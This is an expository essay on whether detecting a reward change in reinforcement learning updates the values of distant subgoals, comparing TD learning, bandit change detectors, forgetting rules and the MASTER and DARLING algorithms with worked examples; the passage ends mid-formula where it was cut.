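# Does detecting a change in reward update the value of distant subgoals?

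## Rewards, values and subgoals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, and in many tasks it stays at zero until the agent has completed a whole chain of actions. Suppose an agent has learned to pick up a key, carry it down a hall, unlock a door and open a chest on the other side. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1 and every other action gives 0, so the key is valuable only because it leads to the chest. If the chest stops giving a reward, the agent will keep fetching the key unless something lowers its stored value for the key.

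Engineers commonly handle changing rewards in two ways. A change detector is a statistical test that signals when the average of a sequence of rewards has shifted. A forgetting rule gives old observations less weight than new ones, for example by averaging only the last hundred. Both take rewards as their input, and although the chest's reward has changed, the key's reward is still 0. So it isn't obvious that either method will update the key's value. That depends largely on how the agent arrives at that value.

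### The terms, and four states in a row

A state is the agent's situation, described in enough detail to determine what can happen next. The example has four states: at the key, in the hall with the key, at the door with the key, and at the chest. Having the key is part of the state because the agent can't reach the chest without it. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. After each action, the environment gives the agent a reward and moves it to the next state. One run from the key to the chest is an episode.

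The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from there. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in changing environments, defines the value of a state at step h of an H-step episode as the expected sum of the rewards from step h to step H under the agent's policy. A reward on the last step counts as much as a reward on the next one. Many other treatments multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, which makes distant rewards count for less. The key example leaves out discounting so that readers can check its numbers in their heads.

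Most of the trouble with the key comes from the difference between reward and value. The agent observes the reward for each step directly, but it has to estimate value, which covers the rewards from all the steps to come. Picking up the key has a reward of 0, but being at the key has a value of 1 as long as the chest gives a reward. A subgoal is a state like this, worth reaching only because it leads towards a later reward. Its distance is the number of steps from it to that reward, counting the rewarded step as one.

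| State | What the agent does there | Distance | Reward before the change | Reward after | Stored value | Correct value after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key | picks up the key, goes into the hall | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hall | walks to the door | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Door | unlocks it, goes through | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chest | opens the chest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All four stored values were correct until the chest stopped giving a reward. Now all four are too high by 1, although only one reward has changed. The example keeps everything else fixed, but Gerogiannis and colleagues also allow changes in the transitions, the chances of moving from one state to another. If the door jammed, for example, the key would become worthless even though the chest's reward had not changed. A detector that observed only rewards would then have even less evidence of the change.

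### Stored values and values worked out afresh

An agent can either store the key's value in memory and look it up, or calculate it each time it is needed for a decision.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call the first way "caching". A cached value is a single number that sums up the long-run reward an agent has learned to expect from a state or an action. They analyse how animals choose actions in a laboratory task similar to the key example. A hungry rat presses a lever, which releases a food pellet, and then enters the compartment where the pellet lies. The lever press earns nothing by itself. In their diagram of the cached version, pressing the lever in the initial state has a value of 1, and so does entering the compartment once the food is there. Entering without pressing first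 has a value of 0.

Those numbers contain no information about pellets. If the experimenter makes the food unattractive, say by feeding the rat beforehand, the lever keeps its value of 1 because that value has no link to the outcome it came from. Daw and colleagues describe such values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves". Similarly, the key's stored value of 1 has no link to the chest, so the agent can't look up which of its stored values the chest's failure affects.

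To recalculate a value, the agent needs a model of the task, which records the state that follows each action and the reward for each step. For the key, it adds 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 and gets 1. Once the model records a reward of 0 for the chest, the next calculation gives 0 for the key, and the agent doesn't need to walk down the hall again first. Reinforcement learning researchers call methods of this kind model-based, and methods that rely only on cached values model-free.

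The drawback is that recalculating values can take a lot of computation. The sum has four terms when each state has one action, but with ten actions per state there are 10,000 possible sequences of four actions, and the number grows tenfold with each further step. Daw and colleagues note that searching a deep tree of possibilities takes memory and time and is prone to error, and that in practice the search has to skip some branches. Kool et al. (2018), writing on how the two strategies compete in people, likewise observe that a model-based strategy is bound to take more time and computation than looking up a stored value. That is why cached values are so common, and why it matters what happens to them when a reward changes. An agent that recalculated everything at every decision would have no stale value for the key, provided its record of the chest was current.

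### The temporal-difference update

Cached values have to come from somewhere, and the standard way to learn them is the temporal-difference (TD) update. After each step the agent changes the stored value V(s) of the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + V(next) − V(s))

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V(next) is the stored value of the state it has just entered, and α is the step size, a number between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets, called the TD error, is the difference between r + V(next) and the state's stored value, V(s). The estimate r + V(next) is slightly better informed because it includes a reward the agent has observed. The update moves V(s) toward that estimate by a fraction α of the difference.

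Suppose that early in learning the chest has a stored value of 1 and the door 0.6. The agent unlocks the door, receives a reward of 0 and reaches the chest. The TD error is 0 + 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, the door's value rises by 0.2, to 0.8. Another episode raises it to 0.9, and each later episode halves the remaining gap.

Once learning has settled, every TD error in the example is zero. It is 0 + 1 − 1 at the key, the hall and the door, and 1 + 0 − 1 at the chest, where the next value is 0 because the episode ends.

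The update uses the stored value of the next state as a stand-in for the rewards still to come, a practice known as bootstrapping. The agent can therefore learn from each step as it happens, before the episode ends. Bootstrapping also means that the chest's reward enters only one of the four updates, the one at the chest. Once the chest stops giving a reward, the TD error there becomes 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the chest's value starts to fall. The update at the key uses the key's own reward, which is always 0, and the stored value of the hall. As long as the hall's value is 1, the TD error at the key is 0 and the key keeps its value. The key's value can fall only after the hall's has fallen, and how long that takes depends on how the correction spreads back along the row.

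### Why the methods for changing rewards come from bandits

A bandit is a task with a single state and several actions, called arms, each of which gives its own reward immediately. On each round the agent chooses one arm and sees only that arm's reward. There is no next state, so the TD update has no V(next) term and becomes V(a) ← V(a) + α × (r − V(a)), where a is the chosen arm. The value of an arm is the average reward it gives. In the terms of the key example, every arm is at distance 1 and there are no subgoals.

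Much of the work on learning under changing rewards developed in this setting, partly because some practical problems already fit it. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, mention a radio device that is rewarded when the channel it tries is free, and a website that chooses which content to show its visitors. The rewards change as channels fill up and empty, and as readers lose interest in old news. In both cases, the result of a choice is visible immediately.

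Bandits are also attractive because they simplify the problem. The rewards from an arm are direct samples of the quantity the agent needs to estimate, so a test for change in those rewards is also a test for change in the arm's value, and an average that drops old rewards gives an up-to-date value with no further work. It is still hard to tell a real shift from chance variation and to deal with arms the agent has stopped pulling, since, as Garivier and Moulines point out, their rewards can change in the meantime.

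They assume that the average rewards stay constant for a while and then jump at unknown times, and they study two forgetting rules. One, taken from earlier work by Kocsis and Szepesvári, gives each reward less weight as it ages. The other, a sliding window, counts only the most recent plays. They judge a method by how much less reward it earns than a player who pulls the best arm at every moment, a measure now usually called dynamic regret. Gerogiannis and colleagues extend this measure to tasks with many steps by comparing a method with the best policy for each episode. They describe bandits as the "canonical testbed" for non-stationarity, meaning change in the environment over time.

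A designer who applies a change detector or forgetting rule from this literature to an agent whose task involves a key, a hall, a door and a chest is therefore using it outside the setting where monitoring the reward is equivalent to monitoring the value.

### What has to go right for the key

The rewards in a task with many steps form many separate sequences, or streams. Gerogiannis and colleagues keep a separate history for every combination of state, action and step. In the key example, the stream at the chest drops from 1 to 0 and the others are zero throughout, so a detector can find the change only in the chest's stream. That stream gets new data only when the agent opens the chest.

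Detecting a change in reward does not by itself update the value of distant subgoals. When the agent detects a change at the chest, some part of the program must still correct the stored value of the key, three states back. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) uses a test environment that isolates this step. It has two end points. The first gives a reward of 4 at the outset and later only 1, while the second gives 2 throughout. Only the reward at one end point changes, but the best policy changes almost everywhere, because from most places the agent should now head for the other end point. After the change, the agent trains only in a small area around the first end point. It sees the new reward often, and the difficulty lies in getting that information to states it has not visited lately. A stale value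 also does more harm here than in the chest example. An agent with nothing else to do loses only time by walking to an empty chest, whereas here it passes up a reward of 2 to collect 1.

The table above assumes that the key's value depends on the chest, but an agent's learning can undo that dependence. *On the origin of the reward function*, a paper on how neutral things come to act as rewards, describes a two-step process. A stimulus first acquires a cached value by being paired with a reward, and that value then enters the reward function that the learner uses to make decisions. An internalised subgoal is one that the agent's own reward function or fixed habits favour, whether or not it still leads to reward. Suppose that picking up the key has come to carry an internal reward of 0.3. When the chest stops giving a reward, the key's correct value under the agent's own reward function is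 0.3. Even if a detector caught the change at the chest and a perfect correction ran all the way back along the row, the agent would still fetch the key.

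## What a change looks like at a bandit arm and at a subgoal

Bandit algorithms use both forgetting rules and change detectors. In *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) call a method passively adaptive if it forgets at a fixed rate and actively adaptive if the data determine when it forgets. Either approach can work on an arm by tracking only that arm's rewards, but tracking only the key's own rewards fails completely.

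### Forgetting at a fixed rate

Suppose a bandit arm pays 1 on 90 of its first 100 pulls and 0 on the rest, then starts paying 1 only a tenth of the time. An average over all pulls reacts slowly to this change. After another 100 pulls it is still about 0.5, and if the change had come after 1,000 pulls, the average would need another 1,000 to fall that far.

A sliding window of 100 pulls reaches 0.5 after 50 new pulls and 0.1 after 100, however long the earlier history. A discount does the same job more smoothly. Each round multiplies the weight of every earlier reward by a factor γ slightly below 1, so the average that Garivier and Moulines give for an arm is

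average = Σ γ^(t−s) X_s ÷ Σ γ^(t−s)

Here t is the current round, X_s is the reward in round s, and both sums run over the rounds in which the player chose that arm. If γ = 0.99, the player pulls the arm every round, and its mean reward drops to 0.1 after a long time at 0.9, the discounted average falls to 0.5 after about 69 pulls and is still 0.39 after 100.

These algorithms forget pulls based on how many rounds have passed, so they also forget the history of an arm that the player has stopped pulling. This is useful because they add a bonus to each arm's average that grows as the number of remembered pulls shrinks, which eventually sends the player back to a neglected arm.

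The rate is hard to choose because a short window gives noisy averages and a long one keeps stale rewards. For a run of T rounds with Υ changes, Besson and colleagues use a window of 2√(T ln T / Υ) rounds, or about 736 for 50,000 rounds and four changes. But a designer seldom knows the number of changes beforehand. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to windows and discounts in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (MAB means multi-armed bandit), and instead restart the learner when a detector signals a change.

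### One average or two

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test compares two explanations of an arm's rewards. Under one, the arm has had the same average throughout. Under the other, it had one average up to some pull s and a different one afterwards. The test tries every possible s and measures how much better two averages fit than one. For rewards of 0 or 1, Besson and colleagues write the statistic after n pulls as

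GLR(n) = max over s of [ s × kl(m₁, m) + (n − s) × kl(m₂, m) ]

where m₁ is the average of the first s rewards, m₂ the average of the rest and m the average of all n. The function kl measures how badly an average of y fits rewards whose average is really x:

kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

It equals 0 when x = y and grows as they move apart. The detector raises an alarm when GLR(n) reaches a threshold, for which Besson and colleagues recommend ln(n^1.5/δ) in practice. Here δ is the chance of a false alarm that the designer will accept, which Besson and colleagues set to 1 divided by the square root of the number of rounds.

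The idea descends from the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. CUSUM adds up the same sort of evidence, but computing it requires knowing how the rewards behave before and after the change. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, point out that a bandit player knows neither. The GLR test instead uses the averages that best fit the data.

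Return to the arm that averaged 0.9 over 100 pulls and now averages 0.1. With 50,000 rounds in all, δ is 1/√50,000, or about 0.0045. Splitting the data at the true moment of change, s = 100, gives these figures:

| New pulls | Average of all pulls | Old pulls' part of the sum | New pulls' part | GLR | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.841 | 1.48 | 10.77 | 12.24 | 12.43 |
| 9 | 0.834 | 1.79 | 11.78 | 13.57 | 12.45 |

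The alarm comes at the ninth new pull. Nearly all the evidence comes from the new pulls, because the overall average is still close to the old one and fits the new rewards very badly. Nine rewards of 0 or 1 can't average exactly 0.1, though. In a real run, six zeros in a row are enough to trigger the alarm, and if one of the first nine pulls gives a 1, the alarm comes by the ninth.

Nine new pulls is also an optimistic figure. It assumes the simple threshold, which Besson and colleagues chose because their simulations suggested that the threshold they could prove safe was too cautious. With the proven threshold, which is about 44 in this example, the alarm would come after roughly 42 new pulls.

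### How well this works for arms

The count of nine holds only if the player keeps pulling the arm, and a good bandit algorithm soon stops pulling arms that look poor. Huang and colleagues therefore force a pull of every arm at regular intervals. With five arms, 100,000 rounds and the setting that did best in their simulations, the forced pulls of each arm start out about 4,170 rounds apart. At that rate, nine forced pulls would take some 37,500 rounds, so the detector has to rely mostly on the bandit algorithm's ordinary pulls.

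In a longer test of ten million rounds, the version with forced pulls found 121.8 of 126.2 changes on average, and the version without them found 120.9. The version with forced pulls also lost less reward, but the difference was smaller than the spread between runs, so I don't consider it good evidence that forced pulls matter in practice. The theoretical case for them is stronger, because an arm that nobody pulls can improve without leaving any trace in the data. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026), a paper on automatic control, also describes forced pulls as a remedy for changes that partial feedback hides. Its own detector uses only the system's output in normal operation, and the paper considers only changes that appear in that output.

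How often the rewards change matters more. Huang and colleagues also varied the gap between changes over 100,000 rounds. When changes came about 10,200 rounds apart, their best detector found 88.5% of them. When changes came every 32 rounds, the detectors found only 2% to 5.7%, because they hardly had time to collect samples. Huang and colleagues report an average delay of about 25 rounds, but that figure counts only detected changes, so it makes detection look faster than it was.

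A detector doesn't always beat a window either. In one test by Besson and colleagues, all three arms changed together four times over 100,000 rounds. The GLR method lost 989 units of reward, the window 1,258 and an algorithm that made no allowance for change 2,425. When only one arm changed at a time, the window lost slightly less than GLR, 1,269 against 1,420, though it was given the number of changes.

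Missing one change can also make a detector miss the next. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) show in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* that rewards from before and after the missed change get mixed in the reference history for the next test, so the next change stands out less. They call this "endogenous confounding", meaning that the learner's own failure has contaminated its data.

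These are all difficulties of sampling and tuning. Enough pulls of the changed arm would overcome them, because the change appears in that arm's rewards.

### The same test at the key

The rewards for picking up the key were 0 before the chest stopped giving a reward and stayed 0 afterwards. Wherever the GLR test splits them, m₁, m₂ and m are all 0, so both terms are 0 and GLR(n) = 0. The threshold rises from about 12.3 after 100 visits to 26.1 after a million, so more visits leave GLR(n) further below it.

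A more sensitive detector wouldn't help, because the key's rewards have the same distribution before and after the change. If picking up the key occasionally gave a coin at random, the statistic would sometimes rise above 0, but any alarm would be false, even one that went off just after the chest failed.

An arm's value is the average of its own rewards, whereas the key's value comes entirely from the hall's value. Forced pulls solve the problem of an untried arm, but they don't help with the key, which the agent may pick up in every episode without learning anything about the chest from the reward it gets there.

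### Four streams to watch

A designer who wants an alarm for the key therefore has to look further than its reward. Four streams are candidates:

| Stream | Before the change | After the change | What it shows about the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key's own reward | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Chest's reward | 1 | 0 | that something changed, but not that the key depends on it |
| Total reward after taking the key | 1 | 0 | that the key is worth less, under any noise from the steps between |
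| Key's TD error | 0 | 0, then negative for a while, then 0 | nothing until the hall's value has moved |

The chest's reward triggers the quickest alarm. After 100 openings that all gave a reward of 1, the GLR statistic reaches 13.56 the third time the chest is empty, exceeding the threshold of 12.36. But the alarm doesn't show which values are out of date. Suppose the house also has a lamp, which the agent needs to reach a second chest in the cellar. The alarm at the first chest is the same whether the key, the lamp, or both lead there, so an agent with only cached values can't tell these cases apart.

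The total reward after taking the key has the opposite strength, because its average is the key's value. This makes the key much like a bandit arm whose reward arrives four steps after the pull. A lasting drop in the total means that the key has lost value, whatever the cause. But the total also depends on what the agent does after taking the key. If the agent started wandering off halfway down the hall in every second episode, the average would fall to 0.5 even though the chest still gave a reward of 1. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) raises a similar concern about arms whose internal states keep evolving, because that evolution "can confound detection".

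The key's TD error is the most specific of the four, since it directly measures how far the key's stored value is from what follows. But it stays at 0 until the hall's value has fallen, and by the time it can be detected, the ordinary update has already begun to correct the key's value.

The signal is also temporary, unlike the drop at an arm. Each update moves the key's value by α times the TD error, and the value has to fall by 1 in total, so the errors add up to −1/α. With a step size of 0.5, they add up to −2, and then the stream returns to 0. Without noise, a single nonzero error is enough to detect the change. With noise, the detector has only this short dip to find, and waiting longer doesn't add evidence the way it does at an arm.

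### What noise on the way costs

The total reward looks like the best compromise. In the plain key example, a change shows up in it almost as quickly as in the chest's own reward, because the hall and the door always give a reward of exactly 0. But real tasks usually have other rewards along the way.

Suppose each step between the key and the chest gives a reward of +1 or −1, decided by a fair coin toss. These rewards average 0, so the key's value is still 1 before the change and 0 after it. But each one adds 1 to the variance of the total reward, so a longer hall makes the total noisier while the drop to be detected stays at 1.

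Huang and Veeravalli prove how this affects the delay. When the detector knows the old average, their GLR test finds a change of size Δ, with high probability, within

(2σ²/Δ²) × (√β + √ln(2/δ_D))²

samples. Here σ² is a bound on the noise, which for these coin tosses equals the variance, β is the threshold, and δ_D is the chance of a late detection. The delay is proportional to the noise variance and inversely proportional to the square of the change. The theorem assumes independent samples, and the totals from separate episodes satisfy this if the agent's behaviour stays fixed.

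The table below gives that guarantee for 10,000 episodes, with a 1% chance each of a false alarm and a late one. It also gives a rough estimate of the typical delay when the change comes after 1,000 episodes at the old average. The estimate uses the GLR test for normally distributed noise, whose statistic is about (N × k / (N + k)) × Δ²/(2σ²) after N old episodes and k new ones. The threshold is ln(4n^1.5/δ), as in Huang and colleagues' simulations, and δ is the same as in the nine-pull example.

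| Noisy steps between key and chest | Variance of the total | Rough estimate (episodes) | Guarantee (episodes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 36 | 141 |
| 2 | 2 | 75 | 281 |
| 4 | 4 | 162 | 561 |
| 8 | 8 | 394 | 1,122 |

A detector at the chest needs three episodes in every row of the table, because its data don't include the coin tosses. With eight noisy steps, a detector on the total reward needs more than a hundred times as many.

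The estimate grows faster than the variance because the old average is uncertain. N × k / (N + k) stays below N however many new episodes arrive, so a short history limits the evidence. With 100 old episodes and three noisy steps, the estimated statistic never reaches the threshold. Huang and Veeravalli's theorem for a detector that doesn't know the old average likewise requires more samples from before the change as the variance grows.

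Tests on overall reward can fail for other reasons too. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) studied MASTER, a general method with two tests that compare the rewards received with the learner's own estimates. They proved that the thresholds are so high that neither test can go off in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion steps. Detectors designed for tasks with many steps usually monitor smaller streams than overall reward, so the designer has to choose where to put them.

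### Why forgetting at the key doesn't help

A forgetting rule has the same problem, although it needs no alarm. Suppose the agent estimates the key's value with a sliding window that averages only the last 100 targets, where a target is the reward plus the stored value of the next state. Every old target was 0 + 1 = 1. After the chest fails, the agent takes the key again, and the new target is 0 plus the hall's stored value, which is still 1. The average therefore stays at 1, whatever the length of the window.

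Resetting the key's value to 0 does little better. If the hall's value is still 1 and the step size is 0.5, the next three visits raise the key's value to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the agent relearns the outdated value from new experience.

The TD update with a constant step size is a forgetting rule. A target that is k updates old has weight α(1 − α)^k, which is a discount with γ = 1 − α. At a step size of 0.5, the last ten targets carry 99.9% of the weight, so if an agent has visited the key ten times since the chest failed, the earlier targets have almost no effect on the key's value. If that value is still too high, it is because the new targets are too high, and they are too high because the hall's value is.

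Forgetting can help indirectly. An agent that adds a bonus for poorly remembered actions will go back to the key more often, and if it then walks on to the chest, it collects the one reward that has changed. A shorter memory also lets the key's value follow the hall's more closely once the hall's value starts to fall, which affects how fast a correction travels back. In both cases the new information comes from further along the row.

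The same window works if the agent instead averages the total reward of the last 100 episodes in which it took the key. Each episode after the change replaces a 1 with a 0, so the key's value falls by 0.01 per episode, to 0.5 after 50 and to 0 after 100, just as an arm's would. This works because those totals include the chest's reward, whereas the TD targets at the key contain only the agent's old estimate of the hall's value.

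## Where a detector has to look in a task with many steps

The key's own reward doesn't reveal the change, so a designer has to monitor either the total reward of each episode or the individual steps. The steps give cleaner signals, but they require a detector at every place where something might change. MASTER uses total reward, and the DARLING algorithm uses the individual steps. Both are wrappers that restart a base learner after an alarm. The designer supplies the base learner, which is a learning algorithm built for an environment that never changes.

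### Testing total reward against a guarantee

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, designed MASTER for both bandits and tasks with many steps. It treats a whole episode as one round and a whole policy as one choice, so the key task becomes a bandit in which each arm is a complete policy. MASTER's tests use only whether the episode's reward was 1 or 0, not the state in which the reward arrived.

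In each round the base learner must give an optimistic estimate of what the best policy earns. If the environment never changes, then with high probability the estimate is at least as high as the best policy's average reward, and over t rounds the estimates exceed the actual rewards by at most ρ(t) on average. The bound ρ(t) shrinks as t grows, in proportion to 1/√t for the learners that Wei and Luo list. A clear violation of either condition is therefore evidence of a change.

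MASTER looks for a breach in these steps:

1. It divides the run into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on.
2. At the start of a block it schedules one copy of the base learner for the whole block and adds shorter copies at random. In a block of 16 rounds, each of the four 4-round slots gets a fresh copy with probability 1/2, and each of the sixteen 1-round slots with probability 1/4.
3. In each round the shortest copy scheduled for that round chooses the policy and learns from the result, while the longer copies pause.
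4. After each round it runs two tests on the rewards.
5. If either test raises an alarm, it discards every copy and starts again with a block of one round.

Test 2 is the one that responds to an empty chest. It averages the gap between estimate and reward since the block began. Suppose the chest gives a reward of 1 for 100 rounds and then stays empty for 100, while the estimate remains at 1. The average gap is 0.5, and the test raises an alarm if that exceeds the threshold.

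Test 1 detects improvements. When a short copy finishes, MASTER compares the copy's average reward with the lowest estimate so far in the block. That estimate should be a ceiling on what any policy can earn, so if the copy earns clearly more, some policy has become better. Wei and Luo point out that a learner that has run from the beginning seldom tries policies that used to be poor, so MASTER needs fresh copies to try them again.

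The theoretical benefit is large. If the environment has L constant stretches in T rounds, Wei and Luo's bound on dynamic regret grows as √(LT), and the designer doesn't have to know L. Methods with a fixed window or discount achieve L^(1/3)T^(2/3) at best, even when the designer knows L. With five stretches in 50,000 rounds, those expressions come to 500 and about 2,300, but both leave out constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal for MASTER.

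### Thresholds that the rewards can't reach

In 2024 Gerogiannis and colleagues put the constants back. Written out in full, the two thresholds are

Test 1: 54 (log₂T + 1) ln(T/δ) × ρ(length of the copy)

Test 2: 18 (log₂T + 1) ln(T/δ) × ρ(rounds since the block began)

where δ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither gap can exceed 1. MASTER also requires ρ(t) to be at least 1/√t, so even a copy that lasts the whole run can't bring the threshold below a certain level. For a run of 50,000 rounds, the lowest possible thresholds are about 43 for Test 1 and 14 for Test 2. A chest that fails completely produces a gap of at most 1.

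√T grows faster than the logarithms, so the thresholds become reachable in a long enough run. This is the source of the minimum of 1.24 billion rounds mentioned earlier. With the ρ that Wei and Luo propose for bandits, the minimum for a two-armed bandit is 143 billion rounds. If the gap can't exceed 0.1 because the rewards at stake are small, the minimum is about 313 billion.

Gerogiannis and colleagues give the figure of 1.24 billion for both tests, but it seems to apply only to Test 1. Their lemma uses a smaller multiplier, 18, for Test 2, and the same calculation then gives a minimum of about 80 million rounds. The empty chest concerns Test 2, so the smaller minimum applies, but even that is far longer than most experiments.

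MASTER's regret guarantee has the same weakness. With the constants included, the bound on regret over 50,000 rounds is about 157 million, although no method can lose more than 50,000 in that time. The bound doesn't fall below the worst possible loss until a run passes 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

MASTER still adapts a little without its tests, because it keeps starting new copies of its base algorithm at random times. Gerogiannis and colleagues say it behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random. In their bandit simulations, methods built on standard change detectors consistently earned more reward than MASTER.

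The figures are worse for tasks with many steps. In the 2026 paper that introduced DARLING, Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER needs at least 1.442 × 10¹⁹ episodes before a test can trigger in a task with finitely many states, and 7.7 × 10²⁰ in the simplest of their experiments. DARLING, which runs faster than MASTER, takes 0.83 milliseconds per episode in finite-state tasks. Even at that speed, 1.442 × 10¹⁹ episodes would take about 380 million years.

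In the same paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues claim that MASTER's proof contains an error. The proof needs a fresh copy to start soon after the estimate has become badly wrong. Each possible starting round has its own random draw, and Lemma 17 counts the draws until one succeeds. But it counts only draws from rounds in which the block is still running, and a copy started by an earlier draw can cause the block to end early. They argue that this condition changes the probabilities, so the proof uses the wrong ones. They write in the main text that, to their knowledge, nobody can fix the error, but in the appendix they say only that they doubt there is an easy fix.

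The objection may be less damaging than Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest. Whether a block is still running at round t depends on the draws for earlier rounds. The draw for round t is independent of those, so its probability should stay the same. The lemma also imposes a condition on the estimate at round t itself, which a copy starting in that round can affect, but this problem seems limited to one round, and a more careful proof might avoid it. The criticism of the thresholds doesn't depend on this objection. Gerogiannis and colleagues are promoting a rival method, but anyone can check the thresholds with a calculator.

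### A separate history for every action

DARLING instead tests the environment itself. For every combination of state, action and step, it keeps the reward history described earlier and a separate history for each possible next state, adding a 1 when the agent moves to that state and a 0 when it moves anywhere else. Each time a history grows, DARLING runs a change detector on it. The experiments use the GLR test.

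The transition histories cover cases like the jammed door, where no reward changes. The agent no longer reaches the chest, so the chest's reward history stops growing. The change appears in the door's transition history, where the entries for "next state: chest" go from 1 to 0.

Gerogiannis and colleagues use a case of this kind to prove a limit on how well any algorithm can do. In their family of hard tasks, the agent waits for a while, descends a tree of choices and ends in a good state or a bad one. Only the good state gives a reward, and this never changes. The only change is in the chance of reaching the good state after one particular action, taken at one particular leaf and step. A detector that monitored the reward of each state and action would miss this change.

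The number of separate histories grows quickly. In a task with ten choices in a row, each between two actions, the right action leads to the next choice and the wrong one to a dead end. After ten right choices, the agent reaches a state where one action gives a reward of 1. This task has 12 states, 2 actions and 11 steps, which makes 264 reward histories and 3,168 transition histories, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm.

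The remedy is to raise every threshold, which delays detection only slightly. Dividing the accepted chance of a false alarm by 3,432, the total number of histories, adds 8.1 to the GLR threshold. After 100 openings that gave a reward of 1, the alarm then comes at the sixth empty chest instead of the third.

A designer who knows where changes can occur needs fewer histories. Gerogiannis and colleagues define a probe set as a set of combinations, at least one of which changes whenever anything in the environment changes. If only the chest's reward can ever change, the probe set for the key task is the chest alone. Without such knowledge, the probe set has to include every combination.

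Model-based methods are an earlier way to track the same quantities. Gerogiannis and colleagues avoid them because they can take a lot of computation and memory, and may perform worse when the model lags behind a drifting environment. The memory argument is not very strong for DARLING, because its transition histories record much the same information as a model.

### Why ordinary behaviour misses improvements

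Suppose the agent needs the lamp to reach the second chest, in the cellar, and that chest has always been empty, so the lamp has a stored value of 0. The first chest gives a reward of 1, and the agent fetches the key in every episode.

If the first chest stops giving a reward, the key's stored value is too high, so the agent keeps taking the key and reaching the empty chest. Each visit gives it an observation it can use to correct that value.

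If the cellar chest starts giving a reward of 5, nothing in the agent's experience changes. It still gets a reward of 1 from the first chest in every episode, and every TD error along its usual route is still 0. The lamp's value is now too low by 5, so the agent never picks up the lamp. It gets 4 less reward per episode than it could, and this could continue indefinitely.

So the agent tends to discover when it has overvalued a subgoal, but not when it has undervalued one. Even an overvalued subgoal can go unchecked, though, because the agent visits it only if nothing else looks better. Suppose the key has a stored value of 1 and the lamp has a stored value of 2. The first chest can then fail without the agent noticing. This doesn't reduce the agent's reward until the cellar chest fails too and the agent turns to the key as its next-best choice.

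Many learners try a random action now and then, but this rarely uncovers a distant improvement. An agent that acts at random one time in ten, with two actions to choose from, picks the one with the lower stored value 5% of the time. If the wrong action has the higher stored value at each of ten choices, the agent gets all ten right about once in 10 trillion episodes.

### What probing costs at a distance

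DARLING deals with undervalued subgoals by probing. At regular intervals it sets the base learner aside for a whole episode and chooses every action uniformly at random. It adds the results to the detection histories but doesn't pass them to the base learner. In the other episodes the base learner acts and learns as usual, and DARLING runs no tests.

This separation lets a designer change the base learner without redesigning the detector, but it also discards evidence that the agent collects anyway. The agent finds the first chest empty in every ordinary episode, yet those visits never enter the detection history. If one episode in 100 is a probing episode, the three empty visits that the GLR test needs take about 300 episodes instead of three, even if every probing episode reaches the chest. A designer who cares mainly about failures could also run a detector on ordinary episodes, though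 the agent's changing behaviour would then affect how often each history grows.

The larger problem for distant states is reaching them. In the task with ten choices, an agent acting at random makes every choice correctly with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. It must then pick the action in question at the rewarded state, which halves the chance to 1 in 2,048. If one episode in 100 is a probe, the agent gets one sample every 204,800 episodes on average. In a two-armed bandit, an agent that makes one random pull every 100 rounds gets a sample of a given arm every 200 rounds on average.

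| Right choices needed first | Chance of a sample per probing episode | Average wait for one sample | Average wait for nine samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (a bandit arm) | 1 in 2 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 1 in 64 | 6,400 | 57,600 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,048 | 204,800 | 1.84 million |
| 20 | 1 in 2.1 million | 210 million | 1.89 billion |

The GLR test needed nine new pulls to detect that an arm's average had fallen from 0.9 to 0.1. The detector needs the same amount of evidence in every row, but each extra choice doubles the time it takes to collect it.

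Gerogiannis and colleagues handle this with a reachability assumption, which is that an agent behaving randomly is in each state at each step with probability at least p_m > 0. Each probing episode then adds a sample to any given history with probability at least p_m/A, where A is the number of actions. If a fraction α of episodes are for probing, collecting n samples of a history takes roughly An/(p_m α) episodes. With A = 2, p_m = 1/1,024 and α = 1/100, the formula gives the third row of the table.

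Taken literally, the assumption fails in almost any task, because the agent can only be in its starting state at the first step. It presumably covers only the states that can occur at a given step. Some assumption like this is necessary, since no detector can find a change in a place the agent never visits. But it requires only that p_m be greater than 0, and detection would be hopeless in practice if p_m were one in a million.

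The example's one probing episode in 100 is also generous. In their analysis the frequency after the (k − 1)th restart is

α_k = √(kSAH) / (2√T ln²T)

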